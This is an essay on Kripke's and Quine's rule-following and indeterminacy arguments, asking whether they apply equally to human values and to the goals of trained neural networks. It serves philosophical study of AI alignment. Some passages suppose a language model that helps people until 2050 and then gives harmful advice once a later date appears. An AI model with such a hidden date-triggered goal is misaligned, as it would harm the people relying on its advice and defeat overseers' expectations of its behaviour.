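# Are Human Values as Indeterminate as AI Goals?

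## What is the sceptical argument about rules, and how does it reach goals?

Rule-following scepticism is the argument that no fact about a person makes it true that they follow one rule rather than another that matches it in every case so far but differs in others. The American philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes the issues as no closer to being resolved than when Kripke raised them. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine had reached a similar conclusion about translation in 1960.

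Kripke and Quine devised both arguments for people, but they also seem to apply to artificial neural networks, since nobody writes a goal into a network by hand and anyone who wants to know its goal has to infer it. The arguments can therefore be used to argue that we cannot know what goal a network has, or that there is no fact about it. But if they work for networks, do they work equally well for people? The answer matters to anyone who hopes to make AI systems conform to what people want.

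### A pupil and a series

A teacher asks a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. If the rule is "add 2", then 10, 12, 14 is right and 10, 13, 19 is wrong. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who passes every such test up to 1000, but when asked to carry on writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the earlier examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000", and compares him to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

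The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. He would say the same of 1868 after 1866, but he cannot have thought of every such step, since there is no end of them. He may reply that he meant something general, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that every step follows from this. But he and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence. The pupil can accept it and still write 1004. This leads to the paradox Wittgenstein states a few pages later, that a rule cannot determine any course of action because every course of action can be made out to accord with it.

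In the same passage, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding, which comes from supposing that to grasp a rule is always to interpret it. He says that people show another way of grasping a rule when they obey it or go against it in practice. Verheggen reports that, for this reason, most of Kripke's first readers thought he had badly misread Wittgenstein. Kripke presented the argument only as it had struck him and did not claim that Wittgenstein would approve of it. The dispute over whether he read Wittgenstein correctly does not settle whether the argument is sound, and later writers who apply the argument to other subjects mostly use Kripke's version.

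### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers of 57 or more. (Nothing hangs on 57. Everyone has done a finite number of sums, so for everyone there is some size of number they have not reached.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic now tells her that, if she wants to use "plus" as she has always used it, she should have answered 5. On the sceptic's hypothesis her word "plus" never stood for addition. It stood for a different function, which Kripke names "quus":

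> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus gives the same answer as plus for every pair of numbers she has met (20 quus 30 is 50, for example), so her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" might be correct. It is correct in the arithmetical sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is correct in the metalinguistic sense only if her word "plus" stands for addition, and the sceptic wants her to establish that it does.

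The argument also works outside arithmetic. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. Someone who has never been to the Eiffel Tower has always used the word "table" in a way that fits tabairs, and presumably didn't think about the tower when learning the word. This report uses "quus-like alternative" to mean a deviant rule or goal that agrees with the intended one on every case so far but departs from it later.

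One objection is that nobody learns addition from a list of sums. Children learn a method, in which they count two heaps of marbles separately, push them together and count the lot. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a lecture handout, gives the sceptic's reply. She learned the word "count" from a finite number of cases too, so perhaps she meant "quount", an operation that goes differently for heaps of more than 57. If she adds that the size of the heap was never supposed to matter, the sceptic will ask what she meant by that. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about the words in any explanation she gives. Kripke also considers and rejects many other facts that might settle what she meant, including what she is disposed to answer and what she experiences when she adds.

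### Why the sceptic grants perfect knowledge

Kripke's sceptic grants that she remembers everything, reasons without error and has access to every fact about her behaviour and her mind. She may cite any kind of fact in reply, including facts about her inner experience. The puzzle therefore can't be that there is a fact in her past that she has merely lost track of.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains why it matters that the sceptic grants us access to all the facts. A sceptic about knowledge relies on the limits of human cognitive powers, which this argument sets aside. If a person who can survey all the facts still cannot find one that makes "plus" mean addition, then no such fact exists.

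Hannah Ginsborg, as Verheggen reports, reads the argument differently. She holds that the problem starts with knowledge, because if the woman does not know that "125" conforms to her earlier use of "plus", she does not understand the word and so means nothing by it. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which the sceptic is a dramatic device that the argument could do without. On both readings, the conclusion is that there is no such thing as meaning something by a word.

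The sceptic starts with what she meant in the past because he has to talk to her, and he could not state his challenge if he doubted what her words mean now. But if no fact settled what she meant in the past, no fact settles what she means now either.

The argument works by ruling out each kind of fact that might fix a meaning. This is its most vulnerable point, because it succeeds only if no kind has been missed and each rejection is fair. Boghossian does not accept the sceptical conclusion. He defends facts about meaning that do not reduce to facts of any other kind, a possibility that Kripke had considered and dismissed.

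### What an answer would have to do

Kripke sets two conditions for any fact that would answer the sceptic. It must determine that the speaker means addition and not quaddition for every pair of numbers, including those she will never encounter. It must also show why she is justified in answering "125", rather than merely guessing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the Constitution Demand and the Normativity Demand.

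The Normativity Demand is easier to see in a case of error. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry the one, and answers 115. We could predict this answer from a complete description of her habits, but we could not tell from it that the answer is a mistake, which it is if she means addition. To answer the sceptic, then, we need a fact that settles what she should say, and a fact about what she will say does not obviously do that.

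Almost all philosophers accept the Constitution Demand, but they disagree about the other demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), some take it to mean that anyone who means something by a word is thereby obliged to use it in a certain way, while others deny that meaning imposes obligations at all. On Boghossian's modest reading, a meaningful word has conditions of correct use, and whatever gives the word its meaning must fix those conditions. This reading is enough to extend the argument to goals, because a goal sorts outcomes into success and failure, just as a word's meaning sorts uses into correct and incorrect.

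### Quine's rabbit

Quine approaches the problem through translation. A linguist is working on an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses "rabbit", tries the word out on other occasions and watches for assent. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, so a speaker who meant "rabbit-stage" would assent at the same moments. Quine held, more generally, that two translation manuals could each fit all the facts about how people speak and still give translations that are in no sense equivalent. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, stresses that the thesis is that there is no fact for the linguist to find, not that the linguist's evidence is incomplete. Bostrom was not persuaded by the arguments for or against the thesis, and thought that the degree of indeterminacy was probably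 not very high. Kripke's sceptic allows the speaker to consult her own mind, so his argument avoids an obvious objection to Quine's, which is that it considers only behaviour when the speaker surely knows what she means.

### Induction, underdetermination and indeterminacy

It is easy to slide between three different claims here, and the argument about AI goes wrong when people do.

Ordinary doubt about induction concerns whether the future will resemble the past. The pupil has always written 1002 after 1000, but tomorrow he may write something else because he is bored or ill, even if nobody doubts which rule he was taught.

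Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several hypotheses, though one of them may be true. The pupil's exercises up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and the bent rule. Asking him for the next number can rule out one of these, but not other rivals that diverge only after a million.

Indeterminacy is the claim that no fact makes one of the hypotheses true and the others false. If the pupil's rule is indeterminate, a longer test, a brain scan or an honest confession will not reveal it.

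The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" can be used to state two closely related puzzles, one about prediction and one about meaning. Something is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines is also grue, so past experience seems to support equally the predictions that emeralds will later be blue and that they will stay green. Goodman's puzzle is about these predictions, while Kripke's sceptic asks whether people who said "green" in the past meant green or grue.

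A finite record of behaviour by itself establishes only underdetermination. To establish indeterminacy, Kripke must also rule out every other kind of fact that could settle which rule is being followed, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that step. Anyone who concludes from a network's finite training data that there is no fact about its goal has skipped that step.

### From words to desires and goals

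Beliefs, intentions and desires have conditions of correctness, as words do. A belief can be true or false, and an intention can be carried out or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to smoke one particular cigar, which is satisfied by smoking that cigar but not by smoking a different brand. The content of a word, thought, desire or goal is what it is about, and so what makes it true, correct or satisfied. A goal here is what a system's behaviour aims at, so that some outcomes count as success and others as failure. Since goals have content, the sceptic can ask the same question about a goal that he asked about "plus".

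Boghossian argues that one cannot accept the sceptic's conclusion about words without extending it to thoughts and desires. If words get their meaning from the thoughts behind them, a sceptic who leaves thoughts alone has not threatened words either. If thoughts instead get their content from words, the doubt about words applies to thoughts too. Colin McGinn had objected that Kripke's demand for correctness has no clear sense for concepts, because someone who uses a concept with a new content is using a different concept, not misusing the old one. Boghossian replies that McGinn misunderstands the demand. The sceptic needs only some state or event with a content, and can then ask what gives it that content rather than another.

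A nurse might say that her goal is to help people. The sceptic replies that it could equally be to help people until 1 January 2050, since everything she has done so far fits both. She will protest that she never thought of a date. The sceptic can agree, since nobody thought of the Eiffel Tower when they learned the word "table" either. If she says that she means to help people always, he will ask what made her word "always" mean *always* and not *always until 2050*. The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses goals with a date in them in an argument about AI. The ordinary vagueness of "help" is a separate problem, which makes it hard to say whether a comforting lie helps a patient even without the sceptic's argument.

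### Trained networks and the parity claim

Nobody worries that a nurse will turn on her patients in 2050, but the corresponding worry about an AI system sounds less silly because of how people make these systems. A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network performs well on a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of performance, but they don't choose the weights one by one or write "help people" into the network. They have to infer its goal from what it does or from study of its inner workings. Because the training examples are finite, they fit "help people" and "help people until 2050" equally well.

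Several authors have seen the connection with Wittgenstein. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) points out that we may be able to state a rule that fits a network's behaviour without knowing that the rule structures that behaviour. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the quus argument to language models and concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses of words cannot capture their meaning. That may be so, but people also learn words from finite past uses, so the argument counts against networks in particular only if people have something more to go on.

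*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) proposes that a machine can produce outputs that match addition without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can correct a performance and ask for its justification. But the paper also accepts Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to go on. This applies equally to an isolated human being. Any difference between people and networks must therefore come from membership in a practice, and it remains to be shown that people have this and networks lack it.

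The opposite view is the parity claim, which says that the sceptical arguments work exactly as well against human goals as against the goals of networks. The best reason for it is a 1990 remark by Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The arguments rely only on features of content, not on facts about whatever has the content, so they would apply to anything said to have content. If that is right, it makes no difference whether a goal belongs to a brain or to a set of weights. The parity claim does not imply that the arguments succeed, and someone who thinks they fail everywhere can accept it. It also assumes that networks have goals, which some philosophers would deny.

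People could draw two quite different conclusions from parity. The reassuring one is that quus-like alternatives are no special reason to fear AI, because they are always available for other people's goals too, and we still live among other people and trust them with a good deal. This is a tu quoque reply, which answers an objection to AI by showing that the same objection applies to us. The bleak conclusion concerns AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems conform to some target, such as people's instructions, intentions, preferences or values. If no fact settles what people want, alignment has no definite target.

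These conclusions need different premises. The reassuring one can start from underdetermination, because it requires only that our evidence about people be no better in this respect than our evidence about networks. The bleak one requires that human goals be indeterminate, because if they are merely hard to know, alignment still has a target.

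## Does the argument apply to people as much as to neural networks?

The case for treating people and neural networks alike starts from the fact that the sceptic's argument needs only something with content. If a person means horse by "horse", then, as Boghossian notes, there is an unlimited number of truths about where she would be right to use the word. She would be right to apply it to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, but not to cows anywhere. Both of the sceptic's demands come from this feature of content, so neither is specific to brains.

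Boghossian does add the condition that the content must belong to some state, event or particular thing, because otherwise the sceptic would have nothing whose dispositions or correctness could be discussed. That thing need not have any internal grammar, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he seemed at this stage to assume that it had to be linguistic in some way. That requirement would matter for networks, since nothing in a network's weights need spell out the words "help people". But a thirsty person need not have a sentence in mind either, so the requirement would also exempt many human desires from the argument.

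The sceptic can ask the same question about a person and a network, but this only partly supports the parity claim. His argument succeeds only if it rules out every possible answer, and people might have an answer that networks lack. To find out, we have to go through the kinds of fact that Kripke considered, look for the nearest counterpart of each in a network, and see whether his objection still works.

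### Past use, instructions and images

A person might first cite what she has said in the past as evidence of what she meant. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, considers someone who claims that yesterday she meant green by "green". She can point to everything she has called green and to more complicated remarks, such as those about what other people believe to be green. But this evidence is finite, so with enough ingenuity the sceptic can find an unwelcome interpretation that fits it.

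A network's training data corresponds to a person's past remarks. The person made those remarks herself, while other people wrote most of a language model's training text. This difference may matter for other purposes, but it doesn't reduce the number of rules that fit the data. Neither does the size of the data, as long as it is finite.

She might say instead that she once gave herself a general instruction, now "engraved on my mind as on a slate", in Kripke's phrase. Wright supposes she remembers thinking that a thing never has to change colour on a certain date for "green" to keep applying to it. This seems to rule out grue. The sceptic replies that by "colour" she may have meant "schmolor", which stands to grue as colour stands to green. A thing that stays grue does not change its schmolor, so her instruction would not rule out grue. She needs a general thought to cover all the cases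 she cares about, but such a thought helps only if something has already fixed its meaning.

Developers give networks instructions too, by putting a written prompt before the user's text or by training the network with a "constitution", a document of principles for its behaviour. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule in symbols is open to endless interpretation, and that any rule about how to interpret it needs interpreting too. They present this as a problem for machines but take it from Wittgenstein, and one of their best examples is about people. American football players once invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it, so the game's authorities had to outlaw it.

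The wedge, however, was within the existing rules, so it differs from a quus-like alternative. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 is doing what everyone else takes the rule to forbid. The wedge example shows that rule-makers fail to foresee things. The part of Kripke's argument that carries over is the regress of interpretations, which is the same for people and machines. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, treat both human and machine rule-following as computation and conclude that it is "rules all the way down". Badea and Artus think that values outside the rules guide people in interpreting them, but the sceptic can ask what gives those values their content.

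A developer who writes a prompt means something by it, in a language that many people share. If the developer's words have a definite meaning, there is a fact about what the developer told the network to do, but it does not follow that the network has the goal of doing it.

Mental images do no better than instructions. Someone might picture two heaps of marbles coming together when she adds. Wright points out that an image can settle no more than the real object would if it were in front of her, so it adds one more case to a finite stock. In a network the nearest thing is an internal feature, a pattern of activity that researchers can match to something such as a colour or a place. If a pattern has appeared for every green thing that they have tried, it has also appeared for every grue thing. (Whether the conscious character of a human image makes a difference is the subject of the next section.)

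### Simplicity, primitive states and abstract meanings

Addition is simpler than quaddition, but Kripke argues that this can't settle which one the woman meant, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is some fact that they are hypotheses about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further objection, which Kripke and Wright share. The woman knows that "125" fits what she meant by "plus" without working out which hypothesis best explains her past answers. If simplicity settled her meaning, it would be hard to explain how she knows it so easily.

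Many researchers think that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that it tends to find simple functions before complicated ones. This may well explain why a network handles new examples in one way and not another, but explaining how the network came to behave as it does leaves open which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. The objection about self-knowledge does not apply to networks, because nobody has to suppose that a network knows its own goal without inference. So on this point simplicity may be a better answer for networks than for people.

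Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, one that consists in nothing else. Kripke considers this reply desperate because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious, and he cannot see how any finite state of a mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Boghossian takes the idea more seriously, at least for thoughts. Such a state has no obvious counterpart in a network, but nobody can point to one in a brain either, since by definition it is not identical to any pattern of neurons. People might have primitive states of meaning while networks have none, in which case the argument would not apply equally to both.

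But the proposal gives no way to tell who has these states. In a later paper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian argues that facts about meaning, if determinate, cannot depend wholly on facts of other kinds. If he is right, two systems could match in every other respect and still differ in what they mean, so comparing neurons with weights could not show that people have meanings and networks don't. Anyone who uses primitive states to distinguish people from networks needs some other reason to think that only people have them.

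The last of these candidates is an abstract meaning. Some philosophers follow the German logician Gottlob Frege in holding that meanings exist independently of anyone's mind and that different people can grasp the same one. The sceptic accepts that the addition function exists and fixes the sum of any two numbers. But he asks what makes a state of a finite mind a grasp of addition rather than quaddition, and he can ask the same about a neural network's finite set of weights.

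### Machines that break down

One might suggest that the woman is a kind of machine whose workings embody addition. Kripke discussed this suggestion briefly in his book and at greater length in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which can run on many different kinds of hardware. His argument is relevant here because a neural network does run on a machine.

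A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot multiply numbers of every size, so if the brain is such a machine, no program it runs gives the product in every case. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and can multiply any two numbers, so the functionalist may appeal to one instead. But Kripke points out that a Turing machine is an abstract program. A physical object that runs the program has limited memory, sometimes goes wrong and eventually stops for good.

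We can define "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers when both are below some limit, and zero otherwise, with the limit so high that nobody will ever reach it. Everything a pocket calculator has done or will do fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

Kripke rejects the natural reply that the calculator would give the product of any two numbers if it never broke down. He answers, in what Burgess calls the most crucial point in the discussion, that breaking down is not a physical property. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and physics does not determine what an object should do. We can say only that it malfunctions *if we consider it as running a certain program*. Suppose someone manages to enter a number above the limit and the calculator shows zero. It has broken down if it is a multiplier but is working perfectly if it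 is a nultiplier, even though the wires and currents are the same in both cases.

We settle the matter for an ordinary calculator by asking what its designers intended. Kripke contrasts this with an object that just fell from the sky. He notes that functionalists would not usually want to say that a god designed the brain, and Burgess adds that even a divine designer would be no help unless he had told us his intentions. This gives calculators an advantage over brains, though most people would expect the opposite. Whether evolution can stand in for a designer is a separate question, which comes up later.

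Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the problem to computers in general. The same step can be normal if a computer is computing one function and a breakdown if it is computing another. One possible solution is to let users stipulate what a computer computes, but Buechner asks which users have that right and leaves the question open.

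Trained networks fall between calculators and brains. Engineers intend their chips to do specific arithmetic on the weights, so a chip that gets the arithmetic wrong is faulty. But they don't intend the weights to implement any particular method of answering questions, and usually don't know which method the weights implement. They do intend the network to help people. If this intention fixed the network's goal, though, a network that turned against people in 2050 would still have the goal of helping them and would merely be malfunctioning. Training could never produce the wrong goal, but this wouldn't address the worry about AI, because the harm would be the same under either description.

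An appeal to designers also depends on human intentions having definite contents. The sceptic can ask what made the engineers' word "help" mean *help*. Burgess says that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, but you can ask him, and he will say that he is multiplying. Today's language models will answer that question too. Both answers are just more words, and the sceptic can ask what those words mean.

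### A network with every disposition on record

Kripke's best-known target is the theory that a person's dispositions determine what she means. Her dispositions are what she would say in many different circumstances, including those that never arise. One of his objections is that these dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can then choose a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for those numbers.

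A language model seems to escape this objection. It receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that there are 100,000 different tokens, and that every input is exactly 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible inputs is then:

> 100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

Once training ends, the fixed weights determine a probability for each possible next token, for every one of these inputs. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these inputs, since the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Kripke's sceptic grants us perfect knowledge, so we can suppose that we have the complete list of inputs and outputs, which covers every disposition the network has to respond to an input of this length.

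Would the list tell us the network's goal? A smaller case makes it easier to see why not. Imagine a network that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gives a third. There are 10,000 possible questions, and we have all the answers. The network gives the sum in 9,990 cases and some other number in the remaining ten. Here are three accounts of what it is trying to compute:

| What the network is trying to compute | How many of its answers are mistakes |
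|---|---|
| Addition | 10 |
| Addition, except on ten questions, where whatever it answers is right | 0 |
| Quaddition | About 6,750 |

Quaddition agrees with addition only when both numbers are below 57, so the two differ on 6,751 of the 10,000 questions. Each account fits the complete list, because different answers count as mistakes under each. We can do the same with any goal. If we call every output that fails to serve the goal an error, the goal and the errors together match everything the network does.

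Choosing the account with the fewest mistakes won't help, because that would always favour an account like the one in the middle row, and no system could ever get anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker called Smith, who never carries when she adds, and so answers "28" to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and is bad at it, but the account with the fewest mistakes is that she means a peculiar function of her own and is never wrong. To prefer addition in the table, we need a reason to accept ten mistakes but not 6,750, and we can't get that reason from the list of answers.

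Suppose the language model gives good advice unless the text shows that the date is after 1 January 2050, in which case it gives harmful advice. Its goal may be to help people until 2050, so that it is doing what it aims to do, or its goal may be to help people, and unfamiliar dates cause it to make mistakes. We can learn from the list what the model will do in 2050, which is what people alive then will care about most, but not whether it will be achieving its goal or failing to.

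Some rival interpretations of a goal can fit the same behavior without different accounts of error. In Quine's example, a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit-stage (a brief temporal segment of a rabbit) is present, so the goal of protecting rabbits and the goal of protecting rabbit-stages could require the same output on every input.

The list also doesn't cover all of addition. Numbers have no upper limit, but a sum whose digits take up more than 1,000 tokens won't fit into the input. The list is therefore consistent with the network adding, and also with it computing some other function that agrees with addition on every sum that fits. So the objection from finitude applies to networks as well as to people. Both have limited dispositions, though a network's end at a sharp boundary while a person's fade out with exhaustion and death.

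### Can better dispositions pick out addition?

Defenders of dispositions have tried to improve the theory. In a proposal discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn points out that even a glass has endless dispositions. For example, it would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although no glass could survive the journey. Similarly, perhaps a person would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could repeat the steps she uses for small ones enough times.

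Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass. But to imagine the woman adding the enormous numbers, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. What she could do with such a brain, such as beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, tells us little about what she is disposed to do now.

Enlarging a network is less fanciful than enlarging a brain, since engineers can build a network that accepts longer inputs. But they could do this in many ways, and only some of the larger networks would go on adding. To say which were faithful to the original, we would have to know what the original was computing. Kripke makes the same objection to idealising people. Whether the woman with the vast brain would give the sum or the quaddition answer depends on which function she meant.

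Jared Warren (2020) offers a more careful theory, which Berg (2025) examines in detail in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. Warren counts only a person's dispositions in normal situations, where nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general mental functioning. She means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of these situations, she is disposed to give the sum, and if the proportion of other answers falls towards zero as she makes more independent attempts. The theory excludes answers given when she is drunk or tired, because those situations are not normal, and it tolerates occasional slips, because they are rare and do not persist. Warren states these conditions without mentioning meaning or correctness, so the theory is not openly circular.

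Warren needs a way to decide what counts as interference. Alcohol and oxygen both change the answers people give, but we only say that alcohol interferes. To distinguish them, Warren appeals to the situations in which a person's mental mechanisms evolved and developed, which contained oxygen. For a network, the obvious counterpart is the range of inputs in its training. This would make the theory applicable to networks, but it would also exclude evidence. If inputs dated after 2050 are not normal for the network, its responses to them no longer count as evidence of its goal, and those were the only inputs for which "help people" and "help people until 2050" predicted different behavior.

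The theory also has trouble with persistent mistakes. Smith, sober and rested, answers "28" every time. A network with fixed weights that always picks its most probable token will keep giving the same ten wrong answers. We would like to say that both are adding but making mistakes, yet neither has the stable disposition that Warren requires. Networks may be more prone to such errors than people are. If so, the theory fits people somewhat better, but only because their mistakes are more often random.

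Berg argues that the test for stability is too weak in any case. Suppose a woman's attempts at addition are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and she always gives the sum. The sceptic suggests that she means a rule requiring her to quadd on prime-numbered attempts and add on all others. On this hypothesis some of her answers are mistakes, but primes become rarer as numbers get larger, with 25 in the first hundred numbers and only 168 in the first thousand. So the proportion of her answers that conflict with this rule also falls towards zero, and she passes the test for both rules.

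This rule is absurd, but Warren can't exclude it for that reason alone, because his theory is supposed to explain why it is not what she means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general form of the objection. However we describe normal situations, the sceptic can say that a clear-headed person in one of them means something quus-like and is applying it wrongly. It is hard to see how to exclude this without adding that she means addition.

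Berg credits Guardo with a related difficulty, which is to explain why a person's dispositions when she is sober, rather than when she is drunk, fix what she means. We can't answer that she gets things right when she is sober, since what counts as right depends on what she means. The same difficulty arises in practice with language models. A model may be helpful after one prompt and hostile after another, and someone who says that its real goal is the one it shows after the developer's prompt has to explain what is special about that prompt.

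David Lewis offered a different remedy in 1983. He held that what a person means is whatever the best overall theory of her would assign to her, and that a theory is better if it assigns natural properties rather than gerrymandered ones. Green, for example, is more natural than grue. Adding is always doing the same thing, while quadding is doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, which makes it "worse by a disjunction". Naturalness gives a basis for choosing between interpretations, which the table lacked. Addition with ten mistakes is a better theory of the little network than a perfect fit with ten arbitrary exceptions, and a much better one than quaddition.

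I think Lewis's proposal is the most promising of these replies, but it has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's doubt that any single notion of naturalness covers both properties such as green and mathematical functions such as addition. The proposal also raises the self-knowledge problem again, because people do not work out what they mean by comparing how natural properties are.

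If the proposal works, it works for both people and neural networks, because naturalness, as Lewis understands it, is a feature of the world and not of whoever is thinking about it. If helping people is a more natural goal than helping them until 2050, it is more natural for both a nurse and a network. The network might still have a goal that nobody wanted, such as winning people's approval, which also has no date in it and may be about as natural as helping them. But whether the network aims to help people or to win their approval is an ordinary question that evidence can bear on.

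### Can anyone deny that there is any content?

If every reply to the sceptic fails, then nobody means anything, and no person or network has a goal with definite content. Kripke himself calls this conclusion "incredible and self-defeating". The sceptic uses words to argue for it, so if no words mean anything, he has not stated a conclusion.

He could keep the argument but soften the conclusion by saying that all claims about meaning are false but useful, as some philosophers say about morality. It is useful, for example, to be able to tell a grocer who will count out five apples from one with quus-like habits. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this defence relies on people complying with a norm for when to make such claims. If there are no facts about whether people follow rules, there are also none about whether they comply with norms.

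The sceptic might instead say that claims about meaning have some function other than stating facts. Then something must determine what that function is. In the encyclopedia's example, a man called Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan. Perhaps it is correct for him to say this when he plans to write a fugue. Or perhaps it is correct before a certain date if he plans to write a fugue, and after that date if he plans to write a novel. To rule out the second possibility, the sceptic needs the kind of fact he has just argued does not exist. Kripke tries to live with the sceptical conclusion by treating talk of meaning as not stating facts, and Wright likewise doubts that this is coherent.

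Only the denial of all content undermines itself. Someone can make more modest claims without contradiction, such as that we don't know what a network's goal is, or that a particular person's wishes are vague.

I can deny that networks have goals without undermining my own words, but I can't do the same when I deny that people's thoughts have content. This difference shows that the sceptical argument must go wrong somewhere when applied to people, but it doesn't identify anything that people have and networks lack. If the argument goes wrong because it unfairly discounts dispositions or ignores naturalness, it goes wrong for networks too. Anyone who wants to use it against networks alone has to find a fact that gives people's thoughts their content and that networks do not share.

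## Does conscious experience settle what a person means or wants?

Conscious experience is the most obvious candidate for such a fact. The woman is aware of adding when she adds 68 and 57, and it feels like something for a nurse to hope that a patient will recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* calls this felt, subjective aspect of mental states phenomenal consciousness. A list of everything a person is disposed to say and do would leave it out. If experience settles what people mean and want, and networks have none, the sceptical argument works against networks but not against people.

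### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In 1987 the American philosopher John Searle, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, used Quine's conclusion about translation as a reason to reject Quine's starting point. Quine starts from behaviourism about language. On this view the only objective facts about meaning are the patterns of stimulation at a speaker's nerve endings and the sounds she is disposed to make in response. Searle agrees that indeterminacy follows. His example is the phrase "undetached rabbit part", which applies to an ear or a leg that is still on its rabbit and raises the same problem as "rabbit-stage". His argument then runs as follows:

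1. If meaning consists only in dispositions to respond to stimuli, there is no difference between my meaning *rabbit* and my meaning *undetached rabbit part*.
2. There is a difference, and I know this from my own case.
3. So meaning does not consist only in such dispositions.

Quine held that the problem arises even in our own language, as Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. If we have two rival manuals for translating an unknown language, we can use one to translate an English sentence into that language and the other to translate it back. A remark about rabbits may then return as a remark about rabbit parts. Searle thinks Quine's view is most plainly absurd when applied to English. If there were no difference between the two English phrases, he says, nobody could even understand Quine's claim that nothing decides between them.

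Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that we can understand the claim without giving either phrase a fixed meaning. Within any one scheme of translation the two phrases have different roles, because anyone who swaps them must also change how they translate words for counting and sameness. He imagines two linguists with rival translation manuals who each have a sensible conversation with the same villager over an evening, though one believes it was about religion and the other believes it was about particle physics. Gregory thinks Searle's introspection reveals only his habit of taking his own words at face value, as a hunter does when a friend asks him to spear a couple of rabbits and he doesn't ask whether rabbit stages would do.

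Gregory's reply explains why we never feel doubt about our own words, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to know. Hossein Khani puts the difficulty for Searle differently. Quine was a behaviourist about language because he thought all facts depend on physical facts, so anyone who asks him to drop behaviourism should say what further facts there are. Hossein Khani also borrows from the philosopher P. F. Strawson a way for Quine to respect a speaker's authority about what she means. We use people's behaviour as evidence of what they mean, but we say what we mean ourselves without evidence. Learning to use the word "mean" includes learning to do both, and this requires no hidden fact about meaning. If that were all there is to such authority, a language model that had learned both uses from human text might have it too.

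Even if Searle's argument is sound, it refutes only behaviourism. Nobody has to be a behaviourist about networks either, since researchers can examine their inner workings as well as their outputs. The argument also does not answer Kripke, whose sceptic already lets the woman consult her own mind. The sceptic can agree that she feels sure she means *rabbit*, and still ask what in her mind makes it true that she does. In *Consciousness and Language*, Searle (2002) writes that his work presupposes that mental states have more or less definite content. He also wrote a separate reply to Kripke, which he first published in that collection.

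### A feeling that goes with "plus"

Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is an experience with its own special quality, like a headache or seeing yellow, and that a person knows it by introspection. If so, the woman could answer the sceptic by remembering that she had this experience.

But suppose she feels a peculiar tingle whenever she uses the word "plus". She can't work out from the tingle alone whether to answer 125 or 5. It would help only if she also remembered that it goes with addition and not with quaddition, and to remember that she would already have to know what she meant. Wright considers this objection decisive. He argues that a felt quality doesn't determine how to use a word in an endless variety of new cases.

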